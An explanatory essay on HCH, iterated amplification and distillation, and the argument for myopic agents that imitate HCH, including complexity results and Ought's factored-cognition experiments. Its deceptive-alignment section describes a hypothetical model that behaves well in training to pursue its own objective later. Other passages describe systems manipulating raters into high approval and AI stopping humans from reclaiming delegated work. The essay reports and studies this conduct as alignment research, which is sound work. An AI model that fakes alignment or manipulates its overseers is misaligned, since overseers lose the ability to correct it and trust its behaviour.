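# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH) and the case for myopic agents that simulate it

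## Why one would want to amplify a human judge

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process in which a human answers a question while able to consult a machine that answers exactly as that human would if they had the same machine. Nobody could literally build this. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) offered it as the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", and granted that it had plenty of problems. AI safety researchers treat HCH as a target because, if it gives good answers, a developer might train an AI system to give the same answers.

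In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed an agent that decides as if its actions could not influence any other agent, so that it would have no reason to deceive anyone. Such an agent is useless for many jobs. They admitted that it could not even ask a person to open a door for it, but argued that it could still be worth building if its job were to simulate HCH.

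### The oversight problem

A machine-learning system improves using a training signal, a measure of how well it has done. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can work out who won a game of Go. For labelling photographs or driving a car well, a person can demonstrate the task or rate the system's attempts. They call other tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do such a job nor take in enough of it to judge an attempt. Someone could wait for results, such as economic growth several years later, but a system learns very slowly from such delayed feedback.

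In practice, developers often train on a short-term measure that usually correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of users' reported satisfaction. It may be a fair guide to long-term benefit until training optimises it strongly, at which point the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings or to maintain "fraudulent appearances". This can happen without any ill will, because the reward depends on the judge's verdict. If the judge cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, both earn the same reward, and training will favour the one that only looks good if it is easier to produce.

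The difficulty grows with the gap in knowledge between system and judge. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that its overseers cannot follow. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject whatever they don't understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do.

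Christiano doubts that people would keep declining to hand over work they can't check. On AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, he said that if delegating to AI is far more efficient than anything else, people have no easy way to opt out, and by the time they see that things are going badly, the AI systems may be able to stop them from taking the work back. His default picture of failure is undramatic, with humans having "less and less idea what's going on", like a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens.

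A cautious developer could instead train the system only to copy a human expert. Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a spectrum of options. At one end, the developer rewards the eventual consequences of the system's actions. The system may then find strategies no human would find, but it will pursue whatever the reward measures, and maximising even an almost correct reward could be disastrous. At the other end, the system mimics the expert, which keeps its behaviour within the known human range but limits it to roughly the expert's ability. Amplification makes the expert more capable, with the aim of getting well past the expert's original ability while staying near the imitation end.

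### The amplification and distillation loop

Write H for the human and M for the model. To amplify M is to give H a question and let her put subquestions to copies of M before she answers. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the combination. To distil Amp(M) is to train one fast model to give directly the answers that H and her assistants reach slowly. The two operations alternate:

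1. H answers a batch of questions with the help of copies of the current model, M(n).
2. The developer trains a new model, M(n+1), on those questions and answers.
3. M(n+1) takes the place of M(n), and the loop starts again with somewhat harder questions.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the defence of a computer network as its example. Suppose the network is scaled down to an office with one server and one router, and the question "Has anyone broken into this network?" is too big for H. The starting model, M(0), answers at random, so H ignores it and works alone. She can manage only very small questions, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. M(1) learns to judge log lines. In the next round, H determines whether anyone has broken into the server by asking M(1) about the relevant lines and combining its answers. M(2) learns to answer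 questions of that size directly. H can now try the original question. She asks one copy of M(2) about attacks on the server, another about attacks on the router, and a third how the two might interact, then writes her answer from their three short replies. M(3) learns to produce that answer in one step. H has never examined the whole network, and nobody had to know the right answer beforehand.

Repeated amplification could make a model much more capable than H alone. Suppose that H always asks k subquestions and that every round of training copies its target perfectly. M(1) is then as good as H alone, M(2) is as good as H with k helpers, and M(n) stands in for (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) copies of H. With three subquestions and ten rounds, that is 29,524 people, none of whom reads more than three replies. If training continued forever, it would converge to HCH, the fixed point where M and Amp(M) give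 the same answers. Hubinger notes that this would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any real system falls short of HCH by some unknown amount.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search calls the network many times to find better ones, and the network is trained to predict the search's result. But the rules of Go determine who won, while amplification has no such outside score. Its only standard for a good answer is how H splits a question and combines the replies. The method can therefore apply to tasks that nobody can score, but the model also learns H's bad habits along with the good ones.

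Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a directed graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges. They recorded H's subquestions and final answers, trained a second model to predict them, and used that model in place of H to generate the training data, which spared H most of the work. For comparison, they trained another model directly on the correct answers. The amplified model learned almost as fast without being given any correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

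These numbers are encouraging, but H in the experiments was a hand-coded algorithm. Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks. The experiments do support a narrower claim that could easily have turned out false, namely that a model can learn stably from a changing target that it helps to produce.

### Imitation and approval

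The loop does not specify how the developer scores M against Amp(M), and this choice matters a lot. In what Hubinger calls imitative amplification, the model scores well when its answer is close to the one Amp(M) would have given. In approval-based amplification, Amp(M) rates the model's answer, and that rating is the score.

Suppose H and her assistants would have said of the office network, "Probably not, but two hours are missing from the router's log." Imitation rewards that answer most, including the "probably" and the missing two hours, while approval rewards whatever answer H would rate highest. That could be a better answer, such as an explanation of the gap that she would never have thought of but can recognise as right. It could equally be a confident, well-organised report with a mistake she has no way to spot.

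Hubinger sees a real case for approval. People often find it easier to judge an answer than to come up with one, so ratings may carry more information than a measure of distance, and they allow ideas that no human would have had. But approval also directly rewards the model for fooling H, and a bad idea whose flaws take a long time to appear can make the method look better than it is.

In the limit, imitation leads to a tree made up entirely of humans, while approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model maximises the approval of the part of the tree beneath it, and Hubinger expects it to be very hard to guarantee anything about how such a tree behaves. He mentions one way to get back to HCH, which is to base the rating only on the distance between the model's answer and what H would have said before seeing it. This turns approval into imitation, with a human measuring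 the distance.

Approval therefore brings back the oversight problem, though with a stronger judge, so the case for simulating HCH rests on imitation. Approval was later used in MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025). MONA is meant to stop systems from exploiting flaws in their reward over several steps. It trains a system to choose each action based on whether a human thinks the action is generally good, without rewarding the system for the action's later effects.

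### Deceptive alignment

Even a perfect training signal does not determine what the trained model aims at. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) uses the term deceptive alignment for the case where a model with its own objective knows that training will alter it if it scores badly, and so behaves well in training in order to pursue that objective afterwards.

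The paper illustrates this with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The robot starts each of five runs in the bottom left corner. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, at the top left, but its own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and any move towards the wrong corner leads the training process to replace the robot's objective with the trainers' one. The last three runs are deployment, when nothing changes the robot. Going to B on the first run would get the robot there only once, because it would then spend the other four runs going to A. If it went to A in both training runs, it would keep its objective and could reach B three times. A robot that knows all this will go to A during training, so both training runs will look faultless.

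Three conditions have to hold for this to happen:

- The model's objective extends across parameter updates, the changes that training makes to it.
- The model understands that training selects for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* treats all this as a hypothesis and distinguishes whether the conditions are possible from whether they are likely. It says it is unclear when training would encourage objectives that extend across updates. The most plausible case it gives is a task that itself requires planning across training episodes.

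Without the condition about updates, the robot cares only about the present run, so it goes to B straight away and training corrects it. Its objective is just as wrong, but the trainers can now see that. This is the attraction of a myopic agent, which does not choose its present action for the sake of later gains. Hubinger suggests that an overseer could check a model for myopia instead of looking for deception, since a deceptive model may be hiding the evidence. In his sense, a myopic model picks its output by a fixed standard, such as distance to HCH.

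Myopia does much less to prevent a model from gaming approval. H rates a persuasive wrong answer immediately, so a model can fool H without planning ahead. The argument therefore depends on imitation here too.

### Two senses of competitive

Doing nothing is a very safe policy, as Hubinger remarks, and it helps nobody. If safe systems cost far more or do far less than the alternatives, other developers will build the alternatives. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, accordingly sets the goal as AI assistants "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work.)

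Hubinger distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

A proposal can do well on training cost and badly on usefulness, or the reverse. Hubinger discusses a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics, whose main weakness is that it could not be used for many other tasks, however cheap it was to train. An amplification scheme that needed a careful expert for every training example would have the opposite problem. It might produce an excellent adviser, but at a price that no company racing others would pay.

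Hubinger was fairly hopeful about imitative amplification itself. He thought that imitating human language could be a competitive way to train systems for general decision-making and similar intellectual tasks, though probably not for fine motor control. He thought the method's performance would depend on HCH's, because the method approximates HCH. Cotra adds that the distilled model should take about as many resources to run as any other learned model, but she regards the resources needed to train it as an open question.

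### The argument and where it came from

Christiano first posted his definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and republished it on LessWrong on 25 November 2018, as part of a series on iterated amplification. Hubinger's work on myopia began in 2019 with *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, and his 2020 overview already discussed HCH and myopia together. In 2021, *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* added LCDT, a decision rule for agents that ignore their influence on other agents. It cites the 2019 post as the source of the kind of myopia it aims for, and Shimi and Hubinger report that the work started with the case of an agent that "just faithfully imitates HCH".

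Their argument depends on four premises:

1. HCH is capable enough. A human who can delegate to copies of herself can solve problems hard enough to make the answers worth having.
2. HCH is safe to copy. The humans in the tree do not, by accident or on purpose, carry out a harmful policy between them.
3. A myopic agent can copy HCH without a motive to deceive and without losing much of HCH's ability.
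4. Training can produce that agent at a cost that a developer with competitors could bear.

A case for HCH has to show that a single version is both capable and safe. Christiano saw a tension between the two from the start, because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He left open whether a prudent human could achieve both.

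## What HCH is and how it answers a question

### The definition

Christiano defines HCH as a machine that answers questions as a person, H, would if she could use the same machine. In effect, H can consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

The machine appears in its own description, so the definition can look circular, but it works as an equation. Let H(q, f) be the answer that H gives to question q when she can consult a machine f. HCH is a machine f for which

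f(q) = H(q, f) for every question q.

Such an f is a fixed point, something that a process returns unchanged. Squaring, for example, has two fixed points, 0 and 1, because each equals its own square. HCH can also have more than one, which is a problem.

The equation treats H as a black box and doesn't specify who the human is or how long each copy has to think, as Rafael Harth noted in a comment on Christiano's post. The time H spends waiting for the machine to reply doesn't count toward her thinking time.

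Copies of H can do more than split up questions. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* quotes an earlier version of the idea, in which Christiano imagined himself spending a few days on a question. He would have all his normal tools, including programming, experiments and conversation, plus an oracle that would answer as he would. He called the result his "considered judgment".

### One question, down the tree and back

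The LessWrong user Vaniver illustrated the process with a mathematical conjecture in a comment on Christiano's post. H cannot prove the conjecture, but she sees that she could if she had certain lemmas, so she asks the machine about each one separately.

A small theorem is enough to show the steps. Suppose the question is whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. H decides that she needs three lemmas:

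- A: n³ − n is always even.
- B: n³ − n is always divisible by 3.
- C: any number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

Each lemma goes to a fresh copy of H. The copy who receives C knows enough about prime factors to prove it at once. The copy who receives A is stuck, but could finish if she knew that n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), and that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. She asks two more copies, who prove these facts without help, the first by multiplying out the brackets. The copy working on A then sees that the product contains two consecutive numbers, so it must be even. She writes up this proof and does nothing further. The copy working on B does much the same, using the factorisation and the fact that one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3. H receives the three short proofs and combines them.

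Eight people took part, including H. Two of them proved the same factorisation, because the copy working on B had no way to know that someone under A had already done it. Vaniver expected the copies in a large tree to prove a useful lemma thousands of times. The copy who multiplied out the brackets never learned that the problem involved the number 6.

On a harder problem, a copy may send back a disproof or report that she made no progress, and whoever asked her can then try other lemmas. H can also delegate the search for lemmas. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* suggests splitting work on a mathematical problem into thinking of possible angles of attack and then trying each one. The first task splits further into picking out features of the problem and checking whether H has solved anything similar.

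### When the recursion ends

Every line of questions in the example stops because each copy asks something simpler than the question she is working on. The definition doesn't require H to do this. Vaniver wrote that if she passes each question on unchanged, the result is "an infinite tower that never does any work". In the equation, H(q, f) is then f(q), so the condition becomes f(q) = f(q). Every possible machine satisfies that, so the definition no longer picks out an answer.

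Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that H should ask only questions "smaller" than the one she was given. The ordering would have to be well-founded, meaning that no chain of questions could keep getting smaller forever. The whole numbers from zero upwards are ordered this way, since counting down from any of them eventually ends.

A well-founded ordering also determines the answers. HCH's answers to the smallest questions are the ones H gives without help. Her answers to slightly larger questions depend only on those, and the same holds for each larger size. Exactly one machine therefore satisfies the equation.

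Most real questions have no obvious size, but a budget can serve as one. Ought, a research organisation that studies how people can split up tasks, describes this method in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. H has a budget and limits how much of it each copy may use. The copy returns its answer and the amount it used, and H subtracts that amount from what she has left. If H starts with 100 hours, works for one herself, and allows a copy 40 hours, of which it uses 25, she has 74 left. If everyone must use some of their budget before asking for help, budgets shrink at every level and the tree has to end.

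As another safeguard, Vaniver suggested sending the whole chain of earlier questions with each new one. A copy who finds that question A depends on B, B on C, and C on A can then report the loop.

Kennaway doubted that his own remedy left much of value. If every copy is H, he argued, the machine gives only the answer that H would have reached alone, though perhaps faster. That is close to the purpose of HCH, which *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes as capturing what H would think about a topic after an arbitrarily long time. One copy can make some progress, write it down and ask another to carry on. This differs slightly from one person thinking for a thousand years, because each new copy knows only what H knew at the start and what she reads in the message.

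### Solutions nobody wants

The equation may have several solutions when a question can lead back to itself. Suppose H is asked whether some claim is true, puts the same question to the machine, and always accepts its reply. A machine that answers yes satisfies the equation, because H then answers yes too, but so does a machine that answers no, and neither answer is based on evidence.

In comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised two worse cases. HCH's answers might express an irrational conviction, such as that God exists, along with the belief that nobody can communicate the proof. HCH might also answer every question with a message that brainwashes whoever reads it into writing the same message. If H repeats the message after reading it, a machine that always gives that message satisfies the equation.

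Christiano conceded that without well-founded questions, choosing H does not determine what HCH is. If there is a bad solution, he replied, someone has to rule it out, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

The training loop does not by itself rule out answers that persist only because H repeats them. Suppose again that H always repeats the machine's reply to a certain question. Each trained model then gives the same reply as the one before it, back to the first model, whose replies were arbitrary. A strict budget rules out such answers because the copies at the bottom have no machine to defer to, but one of those copies could still think up a persuasive falsehood on her own.

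### How much work fits in a tree

An infinite tree is hard to have intuitions about, so cousin_it asked what a limited one could do. Suppose there are ten levels, and each person has one day and can ask ten questions. H is alone at the top, with ten copies below her, a hundred below them, and a billion on the last level:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111.

That is the number of person-days, or about 3 million years of work. Nine-tenths of these people are on the bottom level, where each must answer her question alone in a day. H receives the result as ten replies.

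Christiano guessed that such a tree is roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that this depends on the human and is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. His guess also assumed that the copies could use pointers, which are short labels that stand for something stored elsewhere.

Cousin_it replied that a day is not enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at different levels would spend their day doing. Christiano did not answer in that thread. Three million years is far longer than humanity took to discover calculus, but each copy in the tree has only one day, so she cannot build on her own earlier work as Newton could. Any calculus the tree discovers has to be passed on in messages, and each copy who needs it must learn it from them with enough of her day left to do something useful.

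### Weak and strong HCH

Pointers are meant to ease this problem. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items. If copies can only send plain text, the task fails immediately because nobody can get the whole list to the first copy. With pointers, the first copy receives a label for the list. It can ask one copy to sort the first half, another to sort the second half and a third to merge the results, passing only labels between them, so no copy has to read more than a few items.

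Weak and strong HCH differ partly in how copies can communicate. In weak HCH, which Christiano's definition describes, copies exchange only questions and answers, and each copy is finished once she replies. In strong HCH, copies can also pass along references to other copies and keep talking to them. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* adds a shared memory that every copy can read and write. With that memory, the copy working on B in the n³ − n example could have looked up the factorisation instead of having another copy prove it again.

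Weak and strong HCH need different equations. A single reply f(q) to each question q describes weak HCH completely, but in strong HCH a copy's reply can also depend on her earlier messages and on what others have written in the memory.

In his FAQ, Alex Zhu considers how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. He thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH. Strong HCH might do it by accumulating knowledge in the shared memory, with the humans as "workers" in a larger system, like ants in a colony. He says he is still somewhat confused about the details. Christiano's guess about general relativity therefore depends on strong HCH, whose workings are less clear and in which an individual copy may understand very little of what she is contributing to.

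According to Zhu's FAQ, most people take "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* puts the two in different complexity classes, meaning that in theory they can solve different ranges of problems.

### Versions built from real algorithms

Nobody has a machine that imitates H perfectly. Christiano therefore defined three versions that use something a developer could have:

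- HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns to get high scores), is A's output when it tries to maximise a human's evaluation, where the human has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, for a given market, is the market's prediction of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

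The first and last correspond to the imitation form of amplification, and max-HCHᴬ to the approval form.

Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P has to predict the final answer of a perfect tree. In HCHᴾ, P predicts one human at a time, and whenever that human would consult the machine, she gets another of P's predictions.

*Predicting HCH using expert advice* gives an example in which predicting an answer directly is more accurate than combining separate predictions of its parts. Suppose H answers 0 to question a and 1 to question b, or the reverse, and P assigns equal probability to each case. The best prediction for each question alone is an even chance of 0 or 1. Now suppose the task is to add the two answers. If P predicts the total directly, it is always right, because the total is 1 in both cases. If it predicts the two answers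 separately and adds them, it gets 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time. It is therefore wrong half the time, even though each separate prediction is as good as possible.

The same thing happens if the process asks for Bob's favourite colour twice and P doesn't know it. The replies may be blue and then green, though the real Bob would never give both answers. HCHᴾ is therefore more like a group of near-twins, who differ wherever P is unsure about H, than many copies of one person.

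Predicting the whole tree would avoid these mismatches, but training a predictor to do this is much harder. A developer can check a prediction about one human by asking her the question, but this doesn't test whether P has correctly predicted how her answers fit together. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* abandons predicting large trees for this reason. It presents HCHᴾ as more promising, because people could probably work with slightly different versions of themselves, and reports that Christiano took the same view. To keep a stray error from spreading through the tree, it suggests sampling several answers to a question and taking a majority vote.

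Even the accuracy of a single prediction is uncertain. The post describes a hypothetical system with K candidate predictors, at least one of which is right about H. The system asks her whenever it finds a question ambiguous, and the number of answers it needs from her to bring its error below ε grows roughly as K/ε². A later note in the post calls this picture "pretty sketchy", partly because it requires an ideally rational predictor, and real predictors have limited computing power.

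Max-HCHᴬ resembles a scheme in which A maximises the score that HCH itself would give. In an earlier version of his definition, Christiano wrote that this scheme seems much more likely to lead to good actions. But nobody can find out what score HCH would give, so there is no feedback to train on. Max-HCHᴬ is practical because a real human, helped by the current system, can give a score.

None of these versions can be more capable than the algorithm or market it uses. Every answer from HCHᴾ is an output of P. If P cannot work out what H would conclude from two correct replies, HCHᴾ will not reach that conclusion, however large the tree is.

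These versions of HCH may well be less capable than the algorithms they are built on. P might be able to predict how two chemicals react, but HCHᴾ gives only what P expects H to say, and H may never find the questions that would lead her to the result. Christiano did not know whether any version would match its underlying algorithm. His intuition was that max-HCHᴬ probably could, while HCHᴾ and the market version probably could not. In the earlier version of the text, he was a little more hopeful about those two, calling them "much dicier". This is a problem for the case for simulating HCH, which rests on imitation, because Christiano guessed that imitation leaves some of the predictor's ability unused.

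### Committees, chains of thought and debates

Many people contribute to an HCH answer, as in a committee, but they are all copies of one person. Committee members know different things and can correct each other's blind spots, while HCH has only H's knowledge and habits, and extra copies mainly add thinking time. If H consistently misunderstands a topic, asking her the same question a thousand times won't help. The majority vote suggested for HCHᴾ can remove P's random errors, but not the errors H herself would make.

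A language model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before answering. It is usually one continuous text, and the model can refer back to any earlier step as it writes the next. In weak HCH, the work branches, and each copy sees only the question she receives. This would be true even if every copy asked just one question, so that the tree became a single line. Limiting what each copy sees keeps each piece of work small enough for one person, but a copy won't know why someone is asking unless the asker includes the reason in the question.

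Debate is more similar to HCH. In this proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. *The Pointers Problem* describes debate-like methods as the "systematic unearthing of objections", which works if every bad proposal has a flaw that someone can explain to a human. In HCH, a copy answers a subquestion because someone asked her, and she gains nothing by persuading the reader. But no opponent looks for mistakes either, so H has to ask for a check if she wants one.

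### Three ways to read HCH

People who disagree about HCH are sometimes asking different questions. In *Epistemology of HCH*, Shimi describes three readings of HCH that he finds more useful than treating it as a scientific explanation. He rules out that treatment because nobody can observe anyone's enlightened judgement and compare it with the theory.

The first treats HCH as a philosophical account of enlightened judgement, to be tested against intuition. For example, an enlightened judgement should presumably consider a problem from many sides and change only if new information comes in. A good account is simple and fits the intuitions that matter most for building an AI that answers questions as people would want.

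Shimi takes a possible counterexample from Joe Collman's work on debate. In it, H is an altruist who wants to do whatever is best for the world. If asked a trivial question, she might describe a cure for cancer instead of answering, because that information is worth far more. But most people would expect an enlightened judgement about a question to answer that question.

On the second reading, HCH is an "intermediary alignment scheme", partway between an ideal and a design. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option, and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. That definition gives no hint of how to build a system that meets it, while HCH at least specifies a structure to approximate. Iterated amplification is one way to approximate it, though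 *Paul's research agenda FAQ* stresses that an AI trained this way need not think like a tree of people.

Researchers who take this second reading assume that HCH is what people want and ask how closely a real system could match it, and with what tradeoffs. Shimi places Ought's experiments on factored cognition under this reading. Factored cognition means solving a problem in small parts, each handled by someone who sees only that part. The experiments can show whether small parts add up to a good answer, but Shimi warns against judging them by what we learn from them about whether HCH is aligned.

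The third reading treats HCH as a model of computation, like the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Theorists replace H with something formal, such as an algorithm or an oracle with known properties, and study what the whole tree could compute. Shimi cites Abram Demski, who modelled HCH as a kind of resource-limited program that can query what programs like itself would output. Theorists can prove results about such a model, but the results depend on what they assume about H, which makes them hard to apply to humans. Shimi thinks that a formal definition of a "reasonable" or "cooperative" person may be as hard to find as a formal definition of human values.

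## Whether HCH could solve hard problems

The first premise, that HCH is capable enough, depends on whether factored cognition works on difficult questions. Ought (2018) set out to test this.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that there is some human for whom a tree of copies, each working for a short time, perhaps an hour, can answer questions at a superhuman level. In his comment on Christiano's post, Harth said it was unclear whether any such human exists. A weaker version, in which the tree only has to match the AI systems that competitors could build, could be enough for a developer.

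The short time limit is essential because, without it, a group could match one person's month of work by having one member do all of it. The hypothesis is that a group can do as much when each member does only a small piece.

For that to be true, H must be able to split the problem usefully. When H proved that n³ − n is divisible by 6, she knew which three lemmas would finish the proof. With an unsolved problem, finding the lemmas may take most of the effort. She can delegate the search, but only if it also splits into small pieces. Sceptics have used the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a test case, because he reached many of his results by an intuition he could not fully explain. To match a machine that reasoned like him, HCH might have to work out how the intuition operates and rebuild it from explicit steps. Nobody knows how much more computation this would take than the machine itself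 used.

Each piece must also make sense on its own, or the context a copy needs must fit in a message. And the tree needs a substitute for years of learning. A mathematician with ten years in a field has a feel for which approaches will fail, much of which she has never put into words and so could not pass on in a message.

One defence of the hypothesis compares H, at the top of an HCH tree, with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. The single person works on one subproblem at a time and chooses each new one based on what she has found so far. H does the same when she sends out her questions, so both are factoring the problem. This is a good reply to the objection that splitting problems is unnatural. But the person who works alone keeps everything she came to understand along the way, while H gets only the answers, so the hypothesis has to assume that the answers are enough.

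### What an ideal tree could compute

Complexity theory gives one way to ask how far delegation could go. It classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input:

- P contains the problems that some program solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as its square.
- PSPACE allows any amount of time but only polynomial memory.
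- EXP allows exponential time.
- R contains every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly in the end, however long it takes.

Hubinger modeled H as an algorithm that can solve anything in P and nothing harder. In his terms, a training method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has a polynomial-time strategy under which a perfectly trained model always gives the right answer. He first proved that imitative amplification with weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he raised this to EXP, with help from Sam Eisenstat on part of the proof. With strong HCH, the method accesses R. Imitating H directly accesses only P, and debate accesses PSPACE. These results are all lower bounds, so a method might access a larger class than the one proved for it.

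The proof for weak HCH uses a Turing machine that solves the problem in exponential time. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. A fixed rule takes the state and the symbol under the head and determines the new state, what the head writes and which way it moves. After exponentially many steps, the tape may be far too long for anyone to read, but H never has to see it. The copies ask only two kinds of question:

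1. What were the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i?
2. What symbol was j cells away from the head after step i?

A copy who receives the first kind of question asks what the state and symbol were one step earlier and what symbols lay on either side of the head, then applies the machine's rule once to get her answer. A copy who receives the second kind also asks for the state and symbol one step earlier. She uses these to work out which way the head moved, then asks what was in the relevant cell before the move. Every question refers to an earlier step, so the recursion ends at step 0, when everyone knows what is on the tape. H asks for the state after the last step and reports whether the machine accepted or rejected.

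This works because i and j are short to write down even when they are enormous. The step numbers in a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps have at most 31 digits. But the number of questions roughly doubles with each step back, so even a run of 1,000 steps would need more than 10³⁰⁰ copies.

Pointers remove the limit on the size of the tape. In strong HCH, a copy receives one pointer to the part of the tape left of the head and another to the part right of it. She carries out one step and passes updated pointers to the next copy. No copy has to describe a position on the tape, however long the tape gets, so the tree can run any program that eventually stops.

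These results show that the structure of HCH does not by itself limit it to easy problems. We can infer much less from them about real people, because a complexity class like P describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, while a person has fixed limits. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that he can solve small cases of some problems that are probably outside P, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. He still thought the proofs were a worthwhile check, much as one would want a learning algorithm to work under ideal assumptions before trusting it in real conditions.

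A bigger difficulty is that these proofs assume H already has the program. A problem is in P if a fast program for it exists, even if nobody knows it. A program that prints a stored proof of Fermat's last theorem is very fast, but mathematicians took more than three centuries to find the proof. Hubinger's strategies show that copies of H can carry out a known method of almost any length, but the factored cognition hypothesis also requires them to find the method.

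Another participant in the discussion questioned whether the results apply to any machine people could build. If machines cannot in practice solve problems outside P, no trained model will reach the perfect solution the proofs describe, and safety arguments about that solution may not apply to the model. Hubinger broadly agreed, and said one would need guarantees that hold for imperfect models too. He regarded the proofs as something like analogies for comparing how powerful different proposals are in theory.

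### Programming in relay

Ought tried factored cognition with people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a project called Relay Programming, in which participants collaborated on puzzles like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each person worked for a few minutes, wrote down their progress and left the problem to the next person.

One puzzle people discussed beforehand was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. The programmer who suggested it thought he would make little progress in ten minutes, but was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours. Shah predicted that with ten-minute turns the work would take more than 50 times as long, which is over 250 hours and would require over 1,500 people. For an easier puzzle that takes 45 minutes, he thought the fifth person might ignore the notes and solve it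 alone.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, heard from a participant that something like that happened. People spent most of their turn catching up on a shared document. They repeated one another's work, and little of it accumulated. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would disregard the document and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. Wentworth says this basically agrees with Ought's own write-up.

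Unlike in HCH, the participants in the trial were different people, so each had to decipher notes by someone who thought differently. They also worked in a chain, where everyone has to understand the state of the whole problem, which a tree is meant to avoid. Ought (2018) had built a separate app, Mosaic, for recursive questions and answers, and started Relay to see what strategies people would invent if nobody imposed that structure.

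Some pieces did separate well. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, which describes another relay experiment, includes a puzzle about prime numbers that needed a fast primality test. Someone could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Programmers have often needed such tests, so this piece already had a clear boundary and a familiar name. Participants don't have that help when a puzzle's pieces are new to everyone.

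### Judging an argument one step at a time

By late 2019, Ought had moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. More than 60 participants were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true.

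An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, choosing one whose truth or falsehood was at least 90% certain. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the deepest version, subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and the argument failed if any step failed.

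The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the deepest arguments and the most favourable way of combining judgments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. It was 69% accurate overall and rarely made the error that worried Ought most, which was accepting a false claim.

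Ought chose how to combine judgments after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. With a more ordinary setting, accuracy fell to 59%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges of the same step disagreed widely. The results also do not show that two levels of argument work better than one, although the two-level version gave judges of the main claim more text to read.

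One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Ebert meant immature adults, and a reader of the whole review could tell this from details such as one character being a college graduate. But those details were spread through the text, and no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. True claims could also be hard to support with a few short quotations, for example when a reviewer spends two paragraphs on scenes that make a film seem avant-garde but never uses the word.

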